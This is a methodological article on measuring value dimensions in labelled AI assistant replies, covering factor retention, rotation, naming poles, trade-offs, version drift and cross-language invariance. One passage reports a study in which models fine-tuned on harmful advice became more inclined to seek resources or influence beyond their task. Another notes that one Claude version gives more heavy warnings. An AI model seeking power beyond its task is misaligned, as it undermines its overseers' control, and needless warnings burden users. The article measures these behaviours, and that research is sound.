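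Parallel analysis can also keep too few dimensions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes shadowing, in which very strong dimensions hide weaker ones. Suppose one dimension accounts for half the variance in a table. The other eigenvalues then average about 0.5, but shuffling spreads the whole variance evenly, so the random eigenvalues still average 1. Parallel analysis would therefore reject a real second dimension with an eigenvalue of 0.9, even though it stands out clearly from the rest. This is unlikely to matter for the Claude axes, which together account for only 15% of the variance.

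Weak links between labels and dimensions are a more relevant problem. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* simulated variables, split evenly between ones and zeros, from a known number of factors. With 1,000 rows, weakly correlated factors and ordinary correlations, the strict version of parallel analysis found the right number of factors 96% of the time when they explained much of each variable, but only 6% of the time when they explained little. Exploratory graph analysis, which looks for clusters in a network of variables, was right 99% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

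### Six factors in requests for advice

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) document their choice of six factors unusually well in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*. They studied users' requests rather than assistants' replies, using 16,447 first messages asking for advice from three public collections of chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the constraints, preferences and personal details in each message, and the researchers turned the results into 19 features, such as how specific the request was and how many alternatives it named.

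The sixth eigenvalue was 1.042, slightly above the sixth random eigenvalue from both simulated data (1.026) and shuffled columns (1.027), so the sixth factor narrowly passed both tests. The seventh eigenvalue was 0.965 and failed both. Keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above one would also have given six. But an eigenvalue of 1.042 is hardly more than the variance of a single feature, so the sixth factor summarises very little.

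An earlier draft had seven factors, including a hedging factor produced by two identical columns. Both contained the number of hedging words divided by the length of the message. Two identical columns that correlate with nothing else always form an axis with an eigenvalue of 2, which easily passes any of the rules. The hedging factor disappeared after the researchers removed one of the columns.

They also checked whether the factors reappeared in new data, by splitting the messages in half and running the analysis on each half. To compare the results they used Tucker's congruence, which for two lists of loadings a and b is

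φ = Σa<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub> / √(Σa<sub>j</sub>² · Σb<sub>j</sub>²)

The congruence coefficient equals 1 when two factors' loadings are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. By convention, two factors count as the same if their congruence is 0.95 or more. This threshold is quite lenient, since loadings of 0.8, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.7 have a congruence of 0.99 with loadings of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

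For the first four factors, congruence was at least 0.986 between the halves and 0.968 between the two largest collections. For the fifth and sixth, it was about 0.90 between halves and 0.81 to 0.82 between collections. To estimate the congruence expected by chance, Baek and colleagues shuffled the columns and repeated the analysis, which gave an average of 0.38, with 95% of values below 0.67. The fifth and sixth factors are therefore more than noise, but they are partly specific to the collection. A researcher who wants only dimensions that carry over to other data would keep four, but one describing these particular messages could justify six.

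However, splitting the data can't reveal a systematic error, and the duplicated column would have produced its hedging factor in both halves. The researchers therefore had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, mark the messages again under stricter rules. Parallel analysis again gave six factors, and all six replicated better than before, but two pairs of the old factors had merged and two new ones had appeared. Two studies can therefore find the same number of dimensions even when the dimensions themselves differ.

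### Rotation

Researchers who keep two or more axes can rotate them without losing any of the variance the axes explain together. Rotation often makes the axes easier to name, and it can change what they seem to show.

Suppose we keep the first two axes from the four-label example. Warmth and encouragement each have loadings of 0.67 and 0.50, while rigor and accuracy have −0.67 and 0.50. On a graph, the warm labels are at the upper right and the rigorous ones at the upper left. Turning both axes by 45 degrees points one almost straight at each group:

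| Label | Axis 1 before | Axis 2 before | Axis 1 after | Axis 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Encouragement | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Rigor | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.83 |
| Share of variance | 45% | 25% | 35% | 35% |

The two rotated axes together still explain 70% of the variance, and the correlations haven't changed. But rotation has replaced the axis from warmth to rigor and the axis for the number of labels with one axis for warmth and another for rigor. Someone describing the original axes would say that the assistant trades warmth against rigor, while someone describing the rotated axes would treat them as separate qualities. Both descriptions accurately summarise the same data, so a bipolar axis doesn't by itself show that its poles are opposites. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the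 company rotated its axes.

This was an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles. The usual method is varimax, which Zhao and colleagues used for agents. It rotates the axes to give each one a few large loadings and many close to zero. An oblique rotation also lets the angle between the axes change, so the dimensions can correlate. In the factor version of the example, warmth and encouragement then have loadings of 0.63 on one factor and zero on the other, rigor and accuracy have the reverse, and the two factors have a correlation of −0.5. This is arguably the clearest of the three descriptions, because it separates the two qualities and still shows how strongly they are opposed.

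Baek and colleagues chose an oblique rotation, Promax, because they saw no reason why different habits of asking should be uncorrelated. After an oblique rotation, the published loadings are usually regression weights, which show a factor's contribution with the other factors held constant. Unlike correlations, these weights can exceed 1, so the loading of about 1.01 for the personal details feature on the fifth factor isn't necessarily a mistake. A loading above 1 is still worth checking, since the duplicated hedging columns had them too.

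### Is 15% a lot?

The four Claude axes capture 15% of the variation in 339 labels. If the labels were standardised and uncorrelated, each axis would explain as much variation as one label, so four would explain 4/339, or 1.2%. Chance correlations in a sample of this size would raise that to about 1.3%. The actual figure is more than eleven times as high. On average, each axis captures as much variation as 13 labels, so the labels do go together in broad patterns, although the axes leave out 85% of the variation.

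This comparison depends on the labels being standardised, and Anthropic's article doesn't say whether they were. If they weren't, common labels would dominate the first axes. Suppose four labels appeared in half of all replies and the other 335 in 1%, with no correlations between labels. The four common labels would account for 23% of the variance, and PCA would return them as its first four axes. A figure of 15% could therefore in principle come from label frequencies alone.

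The published contributions make it unlikely that an axis is just one common label. If it were, the other 338 labels would all contribute less than the average. Anthropic reports that only about 250 to 280 do, so 60 to 90 labels contribute more than the average to each axis. The strongest labels at each pole also mostly make sense together.

Present-or-absent labels also keep the 15% figure low. In the earlier example with 20 labels and one hidden tendency, the first axis explains 26% of the variance with ordinary correlations and 53% with tetrachoric ones. Random labelling errors lower the figure further by adding variation that no axis can capture. A few dimensions may therefore describe the underlying behaviour better than 15% suggests. However, the 15% is a share of the variation that remained after the controls were applied. If the controls had removed 30% of the original variation,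 the axes would explain about 10% of the original.

The figure is also an average over labels, so the axes could capture 15% of the variation in every label, or half of the variation in 100 labels and almost none in the other 239. The second is probably closer to the truth, because most labels contribute little to any given axis. The four axes may therefore capture a fair amount of the variation in whether a reply was encouraging, but almost none in most of the other values in the codebook.

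## Naming the poles and testing whether they are opposites

PCA and factor analysis produce lists of loadings, and people then choose a name for each end of an axis. Readers tend to remember the names better than the loadings, so a name such as "Warmth vs. Rigor" can lead them to infer more than the loadings support, especially that an assistant gives up one quality to get the other.

### From loadings to a name

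To name a pole, researchers pick out the labels with the largest loadings and choose a word for what they have in common. Tuazon, Olea and Juayong (2026) point out in *FactorFlow* that seven factors and 50 variables give 350 loadings to consider, and that the choice of name depends on the researcher's field and judgement. They also note that when two sets of factors fit the data equally well, researchers prefer the one that is easier to interpret. Because rotation produces endless sets that fit equally well, researchers can keep rotating until they find axes that make sense, so a fitting name is weak evidence that an axis reflects anything real.

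A short name can also badly misdescribe a pole. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, applied factor analysis to word pairs from academic articles about COVID-19 treatments. They called one pole "Statistical Rigor", which sounds like praise on its own, but their longer description is of texts that use seemingly rigorous statistics to create the impression that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin reduce deaths.

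The names of the Claude axes have milder problems. Apart from brevity itself, the strongest labels at the brevity pole are about doing what the user wants. One of them is compliance, which would be at least as good a name for the pole. Anthropic describes answers at the execution pole as more polished and confident, but none of the strongest labels there is about confidence.

Separate names also hide the overlap between axes that share labels. Transparency counts towards both rigor and candor, so a model that only became more transparent would move towards both poles, and a reader might count one change as two. Deference and brevity share the labels accommodation and respect for preferences. Each of the three Claude models leans towards both the deference and brevity poles or away from both, by amounts that differ by at most 0.01 standard deviations, so the two axes give almost the same information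 for comparing these models. The shared labels may be part of the reason, but with only three models, the match could be a coincidence.

### Names from language models, and how to test a name

Some researchers leave the naming to a language model. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) gave a model short summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings on each factor and asked it for a name, partly to reduce the bias of individual researchers. The names had no effect on the loadings or scores. The FactorFlow software also has a language model write an interpretation in prose. Its testers rated its usability highly, but they did not rate whether the interpretations were right.

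A language model can find a fluent name for almost any list of labels. Researchers can check for this by also giving it lists drawn at random. If the names for the random lists sound just as convincing, a convincing name is not evidence that the labels in a real list belong together.

Questionnaires offer a better check, because they have published scoring keys that list which items belong to which trait. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) uses these keys to grade the names that models write for unnamed variables. For each variable, it finds the published trait that most of the items belong to, then compares the model's name with that trait. Labels for assistant responses have no such key, so researchers have to test a name on responses that nobody used to choose it.

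Researchers can test a pole's name with 100 pairs of new replies, each pair containing one reply from each side of the depth–brevity axis. Readers who are given only the pole's name and definition see the pairs without labels or scores and pick the reply that fits better. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers. If readers looking for brevity pick the right reply in 65 pairs and readers looking for compliance do so in 80, "compliance" is the better name. Some replies should come from near the middle of the axis, because extreme ones can make even an imprecise name look good. The readers should be people or a model from a different developer, because the original labeller might repeat its own mistakes.

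### Two poles without a trade-off

Even an accurate name doesn't show that the poles are opposites. In the earlier four-label example, each warm label had a correlation of −0.2 with each rigorous one. If that correlation were +0.1 instead, and the correlation within each pair stayed at 0.4, warm replies would be slightly more likely than others to be rigorous.

| Weighted sum | Eigenvalue | Share of total |
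|---|---|---|
| warmth + encouragement + rigor + accuracy | 1.6 | 40% |
| warmth + encouragement − rigor − accuracy | 1.2 | 30% |
| warmth − encouragement | 0.6 | 15% |
| rigor − accuracy | 0.6 | 15% |

Warmth gives 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 for the first axis and 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 for the second. The second axis still has warmth at one end and rigor at the other, although the two traits rise together.

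This happens because PCA makes every new axis uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When all the weights on the first axis are positive, any other axis with only positive weights would correlate with it. Every later axis must therefore have some negative weights, and so two poles, whatever the assistant does. The second axis does describe a real difference between replies with mostly warm labels and replies with mostly rigorous ones, but it doesn't show that warmth reduces rigor.

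The strongest dimension in the COVID-19 articles has poles that aren't opposites. Texts at one pole endorse disputed drugs, and texts at the other are about the pandemic's effects on mental health. Salari and colleagues explain that opposite poles need not mean opposite ideologies. The word pairs at one pole are rare in texts that use those at the other, as one would expect of articles on different subjects.

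### Opposition that comes from the format

A labeller's instructions can create negative correlations too. Suppose the labeller must choose exactly *m* of *p* labels for every reply, and chooses them at random. The total number of labels never varies, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of the *p* label variances, *v* each, and the *p*(*p* − 1) covariances between labels, *c* each:

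*pv* + *p*(*p* − 1)*c* = 0

The correlation between any two labels is therefore *c*/*v* = −1/(*p* − 1), whatever the value of *m*. It is −0.25 with five labels, enough to look like a trade-off, but a negligible −0.003 with 339 labels.

But the effect grows when researchers combine labels into poles. If each pole has 30 of the 339 labels, the number of labels a reply gets from one pole correlates with the number it gets from the other at −30/309, or about −0.10. If every label belonged to one of the two poles, the correlation would be −1. The labeller in the July 2026 Claude study judged each label separately and had no quota, so the effect shouldn't explain that study's axes. It is more of a concern when a labeller has to list the three or four most prominent values in each reply, especially if most of its choices come from the same ten or so.

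Adjusting for the number of labels has a similar effect to fixing that number. If the four labels in the last table are equally common, their total is the first axis, and removing it subtracts 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 from every variance and correlation. Each label's variance falls from 1 to 0.6, and the +0.1 between warmth and rigor becomes −0.3. Dividing by the new variance gives a correlation of −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, so the adjustment has turned a weak positive correlation into a strong negative one.

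Some studies force a trade-off on purpose. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 35 people and 12 language models sorted 140 statements about moral values into nine columns with fixed quotas, with only eight statements allowed in the top column. This shows which statements each person or model ranks highest, but because moving one statement up always moves another down, it can't show whether two values would compete without the quotas.

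Researchers can check for such effects by repeating the test in a freer format. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had a model play different personalities and choose one of three ways to handle emotions at work. If the three options are equally popular, this format alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them. The study then let the model rate each option from 1 to 5, and every significant correlation between a personality trait and an option kept its direction. For example, conscientious personas were still less inclined to express what they really felt (correlation of −0.52).

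### Testing for a trade-off

For coded response data, the simplest test is to score each pole separately and correlate the scores. In the earlier example, the sum of warmth and encouragement has a correlation of −0.29 with the sum of rigor and accuracy. In the new example, the correlation is +0.14. The axis looks the same in both examples, but the correlations show that only the first involves a trade-off.

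Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this test to a 300-item personality questionnaire. Its neuroticism scale includes items such as "I worry about things" and reversed items such as "I keep my cool". Scores on the two kinds of item had a correlation of −0.82 among 20,993 people, as one would expect of opposites, but +0.68 among 56 language models. The other four traits had the same pattern, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.75 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Many models tended to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of an item's content, and five gave the same answer to every item. The usual personality score hides this problem because it reverses the scores on half the items before averaging them all.

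The same reasoning applies to labelled responses. Suppose a reply's warmth score is *q* + *t* and its rigor score is *q* − *t*, where *q* is how much the reply shows of every trait and *t* is its lean towards warmth. If *q* and *t* are uncorrelated, the covariance of the two scores is the variance of *q* minus the variance of *t*, so the scores correlate negatively only if replies vary more in *t* than in *q*. A real trade-off can therefore be hidden when some replies are much longer than others, and comparing replies with similar word counts can reveal it. Comparing replies with similar numbers of labels would not be a fair test, because that creates negative correlations by itself.

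It is also useful to count the conversations that show both qualities, but only if the count is compared with the number expected by chance. If 40% of conversations show depth and 30% show brevity, 12% should show both if the two are unrelated. Finding both in only 5% would suggest that the qualities tend to exclude each other, while finding both in 20% would suggest that they tend to occur together. A large overlap proves little when both labels are very common, because labels that appear in 80% and 70% of conversations must occur together in at least half of them.

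Neither test can show why two qualities seldom appear together. For that, researchers need an experiment in which they ask for one quality and see whether the other falls. They could send the same set of business plans to a model under four instructions and have a labeller mark the replies without seeing the instructions. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Instruction | Replies with warmth | Replies with rigor |
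|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| Be warm | 90% | 40% |
| Check the plan carefully | 30% | 95% |
| Be warm and check the plan carefully | 88% | 92% |

Asking for only one quality lowers the other, but the last row shows that the model can provide both when asked, so the trade-off is a habit that developers could probably change. If rigor had stayed at 40% in that row, the trade-off would be harder to avoid. The first thing to check is whether the requested quality rose at all, because *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that language models were less reliable at acting out a given value than at recognising it.

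*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type with Schwartz's values. In one scenario, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. Ten models responded as a security official, as a civil-rights activist and with no assigned side, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the model argued for the value, lower when it had no assigned side and lowest when it argued for the other side. Prompts can therefore move models between two values. But the scenarios were built around a conflict, so we can't infer from this result whether the same values compete in ordinary requests. Anthropic has used a similar design on its Alignment Science Blog, with scenarios in which a model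 can hardly satisfy both of two values from the list of 3,307. These scenarios show which value a model puts first when it has to choose.

### Which of Claude's poles trade off

Anthropic's article describes a trade-off on each of the four axes. According to The Decoder, however, the data showed trade-offs on only two, deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor, while the poles of the other two could appear together. Neither article reports how strong the trade-offs are.

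A conversation can show both depth and brevity, partly because the brevity pole also covers compliance. A long analysis for a user who asked for one is both deep and compliant. The labeller also marked whole conversations, so one conversation could show both poles if Claude explained a lease at length in its first reply and then answered a follow-up question in one line. Even a single reply can show both candor and execution, such as when Claude delivers a finished sales plan and says which figures are guesses.

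Claude leans furthest towards execution in Indonesian. This may mean that Indonesian speakers get less candid answers, or that they get equally candid answers with more planning and optimisation. Similarly, Opus 4.7 could lean towards depth because it adds explanations, without expressing the values at the brevity pole any less. Scoring each pole separately would settle both questions.

On the warmth–rigor axis, a lean towards warmth in Hindi is more likely to mean less rigor. Even there, the evidence is a correlation across conversations, and uncontrolled differences between users could explain part of it. If Anthropic runs its proposed steering experiments and scores each pole separately, it could learn whether Claude has to become less rigorous to become warmer.

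### Whether models reproduce the human pattern of opposed values

In people, some values oppose each other in a regular pattern, which Schwartz draws as a circle. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested whether language models reproduce this pattern. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values. Each model completed it 300 times under each of five prompts, at two settings for randomness.

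The researchers calculated the correlations among the 19 values for each model and placed the values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. They made the same kind of map from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They then rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between matching values, so a total of zero would be a perfect match.

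With only the questionnaire's instructions, the totals ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, and the maps did not resemble the human circle. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for those close to them 18th, where people rank it first. The match was much better, with totals between 0.10 and 0.23, when a "Value Anchor" prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as protecting the natural environment. Prompts with a name, a short biography or demographic details mostly gave results in between.

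The poor result without a persona doesn't show that the models lack opposed values, because their answers hardly varied between runs and correlations need variation. Running one prompt 300 times is more like giving the questionnaire to one person 300 times than to 300 people. The result with anchors was good: when the prompt named a value, most models also gave high ratings to its neighbours on the circle and low ratings to distant values. They can evidently reproduce how values tend to go together in people when portraying someone, but this doesn't show whether their own replies involve the same conflicts.

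The main finding has held up in newer models. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, with similar value prompts. Their match with the human map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The average match was best when the researchers added runs without a value prompt to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value. Larger models were not consistently closer to the human pattern.

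Results from studies of models' internal activity are less consistent. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for a direction in this activity for each value, both when a model expresses the value unprompted and when a prompt asks for it. Only the part common to both cases reproduced Schwartz's arrangement. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that related values had similar directions, but so did some opposed ones, such as security and self-direction.

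Models' written responses also follow the human pattern only partly. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five values from model outputs instead of starting with Schwartz's list. Risk-taking correlated negatively with social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, which resembles the human conflict between seeking novelty and conforming. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the ten models' questionnaire answers with their responses to concrete conflicts, and found that neighbouring values mostly moved in opposite directions. Benevolence gained importance in all ten models, while universalism, which is next to it on the circle, lost importance in eight. Tradition rose in all ten, while its neighbour conformity fell in nine. The scores were relative, so some values had to fall when others rose, but those values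 did not have to be neighbours. The human circle therefore seems to predict poorly which values will rise together when these models face a concrete choice.

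## Scoring and comparing models, versions and languages

Each response gets a score on every axis, and a model's position on an axis is the average of its scores. Its positions on all the axes make up its profile. These averages are easy to calculate, but they depend on what else is in the sample and can be misleading when the labeller, the model version or the language changes.

### From scores to a profile

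To score a response on an axis, researchers take its value on each label, subtract the label's average in the whole sample, multiply by the label's weight on the axis, and add up the results. They then divide each sum by the standard deviation of all the sums, so that the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Zero is therefore the average of the pool, not a neutral point between, say, deference and caution. Suppose Anthropic had included a fourth model with as many conversations as the others and a position 0.39 towards caution on the published scale. The pool's average would have moved by 0.10, and every position with it:

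| Model | Position among three models | Position among four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.24 towards deference |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.19 towards deference |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | 0.14 towards caution |
| Fourth model | – | 0.29 towards caution |

Opus 4.7 would look much less cautious without having changed. The gap between it and Sonnet 4.6 would still be 0.38, so gaps are safer to quote than positions. But gaps also depend on the sample, because less varied conversations have a smaller standard deviation, which makes the same difference look larger.

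A model's average position also hides how its scores vary between conversations. A model that is slightly cautious in every conversation, always scoring 0.24, has the same position as one that gives severe warnings in 12% of conversations, scoring 2, and is average in the rest, scoring 0. A histogram of the scores would show the difference.

### How large a gap of 0.38 is

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation is

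Φ(0.38 / √2) ≈ 0.61

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and √2 appears because both conversations vary. With identical models the chance would be 50%. In about 39% of such pairs, the Sonnet conversation is the more cautious one.

The share of the variation that lies between models is also small, at about 3%. It is the average of the three squared positions, (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3 = 0.028. The other 97% is variation among conversations with the same model. The 4% given earlier, for comparison with the agents, is higher because it treats the three models as a sample of a larger group and so divides by two instead of three.

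But the gap is not due to chance. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of a position is 1/√103,000, or about 0.003, and the gap is more than 80 times its own standard error. In a sample this large, even a gap of 0.01 would be statistically significant, so significance is almost no guide to whether users would notice the gap. The standard error also leaves out any bias in the labeller, which could easily be larger than 0.003.

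A small gap can still matter to people who use a model often. If someone had 20 conversations with each model, and these were like random draws from the sample, there would be about an 89% chance that the Opus 4.7 conversations were more cautious on average. With 100 conversations each, the chance would be above 99%. The gap also has more effect at the extremes. About 4% of Opus 4.7 conversations would be more than two standard deviations towards caution, compared with 1.6% for Sonnet 4.6, so a user who dislikes heavy warnings would get more than twice as many of them from Opus 4.7.

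### Following a model from version to version

Anthropic has proposed profiling its models before and after release to catch unexpected shifts. If it repeated the whole study for each new version, the users' requests, the labeller, the axes and the zero point could all change along with the model.

Researchers can isolate the effect of changing the model by keeping the label averages, weights and standard deviation from the first study and giving the old and new versions the same prompts. Using the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, because a prompt that calls for caution does so for both versions. If the two versions' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time takes about 800 prompts. With different prompts for each version, it would take about 1,600 per version.

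The same model also answers the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A shift of that size between versions could easily be noise. Kaplan also reports the smallest shift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which indicates how large a shift a finding of "no drift" could have missed. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

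Kaplan then deliberately created drift by fine-tuning small open models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions did not change, although the models had clearly become more self-interested. A company that summarised the four Claude axes in one number could miss a shift in the same way. The measured shift also depended on the test settings. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, one model's self-interest score hardly changed when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained on good advice.

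A labeller's bias is less of a problem for tracking than for a single measurement, but only if it stays constant, so that it affects both versions equally and mostly cancels out. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive AI models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 ranked 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the share they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. If a company replaced its labeller between two rounds of profiling, it could find a similarly large shift in a model that had not changed.

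The remedy is to have both labellers label both sets of responses. If the new labeller also scores the old version's responses 0.1 higher than the old labeller does, 0.1 of the apparent shift comes from the labeller. Guo used this design to separate how harshly a model criticises a paper from how harshly it converts criticism into a verdict. The results depended on what the scorers could see. Opus 5.5 accepted 17 percentage points more papers than Opus 4.6 when they saw only the written criticism, but 14 points fewer when they could also read the paper. A labeller that sees the whole conversation may likewise judge a reply differently from one that sees only the reply.

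A labeller can change even when its model name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found changes in the behaviour of a Claude model whose weights, according to Anthropic, stay fixed. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and in a later configuration it did so in all of them. Researchers can check for such changes by having the labeller score the same few hundred old responses in every round and seeing whether the scores move.

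### Drift in scores and changes in loadings

Fixed weights make versions comparable only if the labels still correlate in the same way. For example, warmth and rigor might each appear in 50% of an old version's replies and together in 15%, a correlation of −0.40. In the new version, each might appear in 70% of replies and both together in 55%, a correlation of +0.29. On an axis that subtracts rigor from warmth, both versions would average zero, so the profile would show no change, even though a warm reply used to be less likely than average to be rigorous and is now more likely.

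Researchers need to extract the axes again from the new version's responses, rotate them to match the old axes, and then compare the two sets of loadings. The rotation is needed because the new axes may come out in a different order or at a different angle. The congruence between loadings from random halves of the old data shows how much the loadings vary by chance.

If the scores change but the loadings stay the same, the model shows more or less of a familiar pattern, such as more caution and less deference. If the loadings change, the pattern itself is different, so a shift along the old axis no longer has a clear meaning. Reporting the two poles separately or describing the new axes is then better than giving a single figure for drift.

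Fixed prompts gradually stop resembling what people ask, and they may end up in a model's training data, so a fresh sample of real conversations should accompany them. If only the real conversations show a shift, the users may have changed rather than the model. *The Moving Target* (2026), which rescored three generations of several open models on fixed sets of 200 questions, warns that successive releases differ in too many ways to show what caused a shift.

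### Whether a score means the same in every language

Comparing languages is harder than comparing versions because the text differs even when the assistant behaves the same. The comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that two equally warm replies have the same chance of getting each label, whatever their language. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, calls this invariance necessary for valid comparisons between groups.

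Suppose half of the assistant's replies are kind both in English and in a language where polite opening and closing phrases are so common that leaving them out would be rude. In English, the labeller ticks "warmth" only for the kind replies. In the other language, it also ticks 40% of the remaining replies because of the polite phrases, so 70% of replies get the label instead of 50%. The two languages then differ by about 0.4 standard deviations on this label, although the assistant is equally kind in both. The label also distinguishes kind replies from others less well, which weakens its loading.

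The usual test is confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide beforehand which labels belong to which factor and check how well that model fits. It adds an intercept, τ, to the common factor model, so that with one factor a label x is

x = τ + λf + u

If the factor f is warmth, the intercept is the label's expected value in a reply of average warmth. (Labels that are only present or absent need a version of the model with thresholds instead.) Researchers fit the model to all languages at once and require more and more of it to be equal:

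| Step | What has to match across languages | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which labels belong to which factor | speaking of the same factors |
| Metric | the loadings as well | comparing how factors relate to other things |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | comparing average scores |

At each step they check whether the fit gets worse. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when a model fits well. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applies Cheung and Rensvold's criterion to simulated survey answers, under which a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 counts against invariance.

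*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) found that the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic a technology seems passed this test. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.003, and the intercepts matched well enough to compare average scores between the two versions. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a less clear result for men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI went from 0.954 to 0.953 with equal loadings, then fell to 0.932 with equal intercepts. The items were therefore related to the trait in the same way for both groups, but a difference in average scores could have come from the items rather than the trait.

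The warmth label in the polite language could fail at the metric step, the scalar step or both. If a labeller rated warmth from 0 to 10 and polite phrases added one point to every reply, only the intercept would differ, so the label would fail only at the scalar step. Researchers can find such a label by comparing replies from the two languages that have similar scores on the other warm labels. If "warmth" is still much more common in one language, they can leave it out and recalculate the gap between the languages.

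However, these tests can't detect a bias that affects every label at a pole. If polite phrases made the labeller more likely to tick warmth, positivity, encouragement and positive framing in the same proportions as real warmth would, the data would look as if the assistant were warmer. Only people who know both languages could tell the difference. Such a bias is plausible, because *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that language models judge the same content inconsistently in different languages, especially languages with little training data. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) applies the translation check described earlier to one language pair, English and Chinese.

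Questionnaires for language models have similar problems. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models scored higher on extraversion in Russian than in English, by an average of 8.2% of the maximum score. The difference could come from how the models behave or from how the translated questions work. Contreras also describes an earlier experiment in which a Big Five questionnaire looked reliable for language models by the usual measure of consistency, but its items did not group into the same factors as they do in people.

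Anthropic extracted one set of axes from all 20 languages together. With about 15,000 conversations per language, it could also extract the axes for each language separately and compare the loadings. Perfect invariance is an unrealistic standard, since *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) notes that it is hard to achieve even between human populations. It would be enough to show that the uneven labels are too few or too weak to produce the gap between Hindi and Russian. Until someone shows this, the gap is better evidence that Claude's replies read differently to the labeller than that Claude treats the two groups of users differently.

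### Other evidence on language and culture

Models other than Claude also answer differently in different languages. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models in 25 languages. They wrote 4,296 questions about 87 human values, such as whether to put one's own needs before those of the community, and translated all the answers into English to hide which language each was originally in. They then trained a system called UniVaR to turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers that the same model gave in the same language.

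They used these numbers to guess which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer to a new question. The guess was right about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance and 4% for the best of the ordinary text representations they tried. Clumsy translation might have revealed the source, so they repeated the test with questions that have little to do with values, such as requests for computer code. Accuracy fell to under 3%, which makes translation errors an unlikely explanation, though answers about values may contain other clues, such as references to local laws or customs.

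On a map of UniVaR's results, different models' answers in the same language were mostly close together. When asked about vaccination, ChatGPT emphasised free choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese. Aya and JAIS, two models trained on a lot of translated text, were exceptions and gave similar answers in all their languages. That fits Anthropic's suggestion that the composition of the training data causes some of the variation. But UniVaR's dimensions are unlabelled, so the map can show that answers in two languages differ, but not which are warmer or more cautious.

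*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) gives a more direct example. The open model Mistral-7B supported the same value to different degrees when given the same dilemma in four languages.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, varied the user's country instead of the language. He chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most, about subjects such as religion, gender and military rule, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. He then compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries, which provide a reference point outside the models that the Claude axes lack. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86), then with those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, and Libya was last (0.28).

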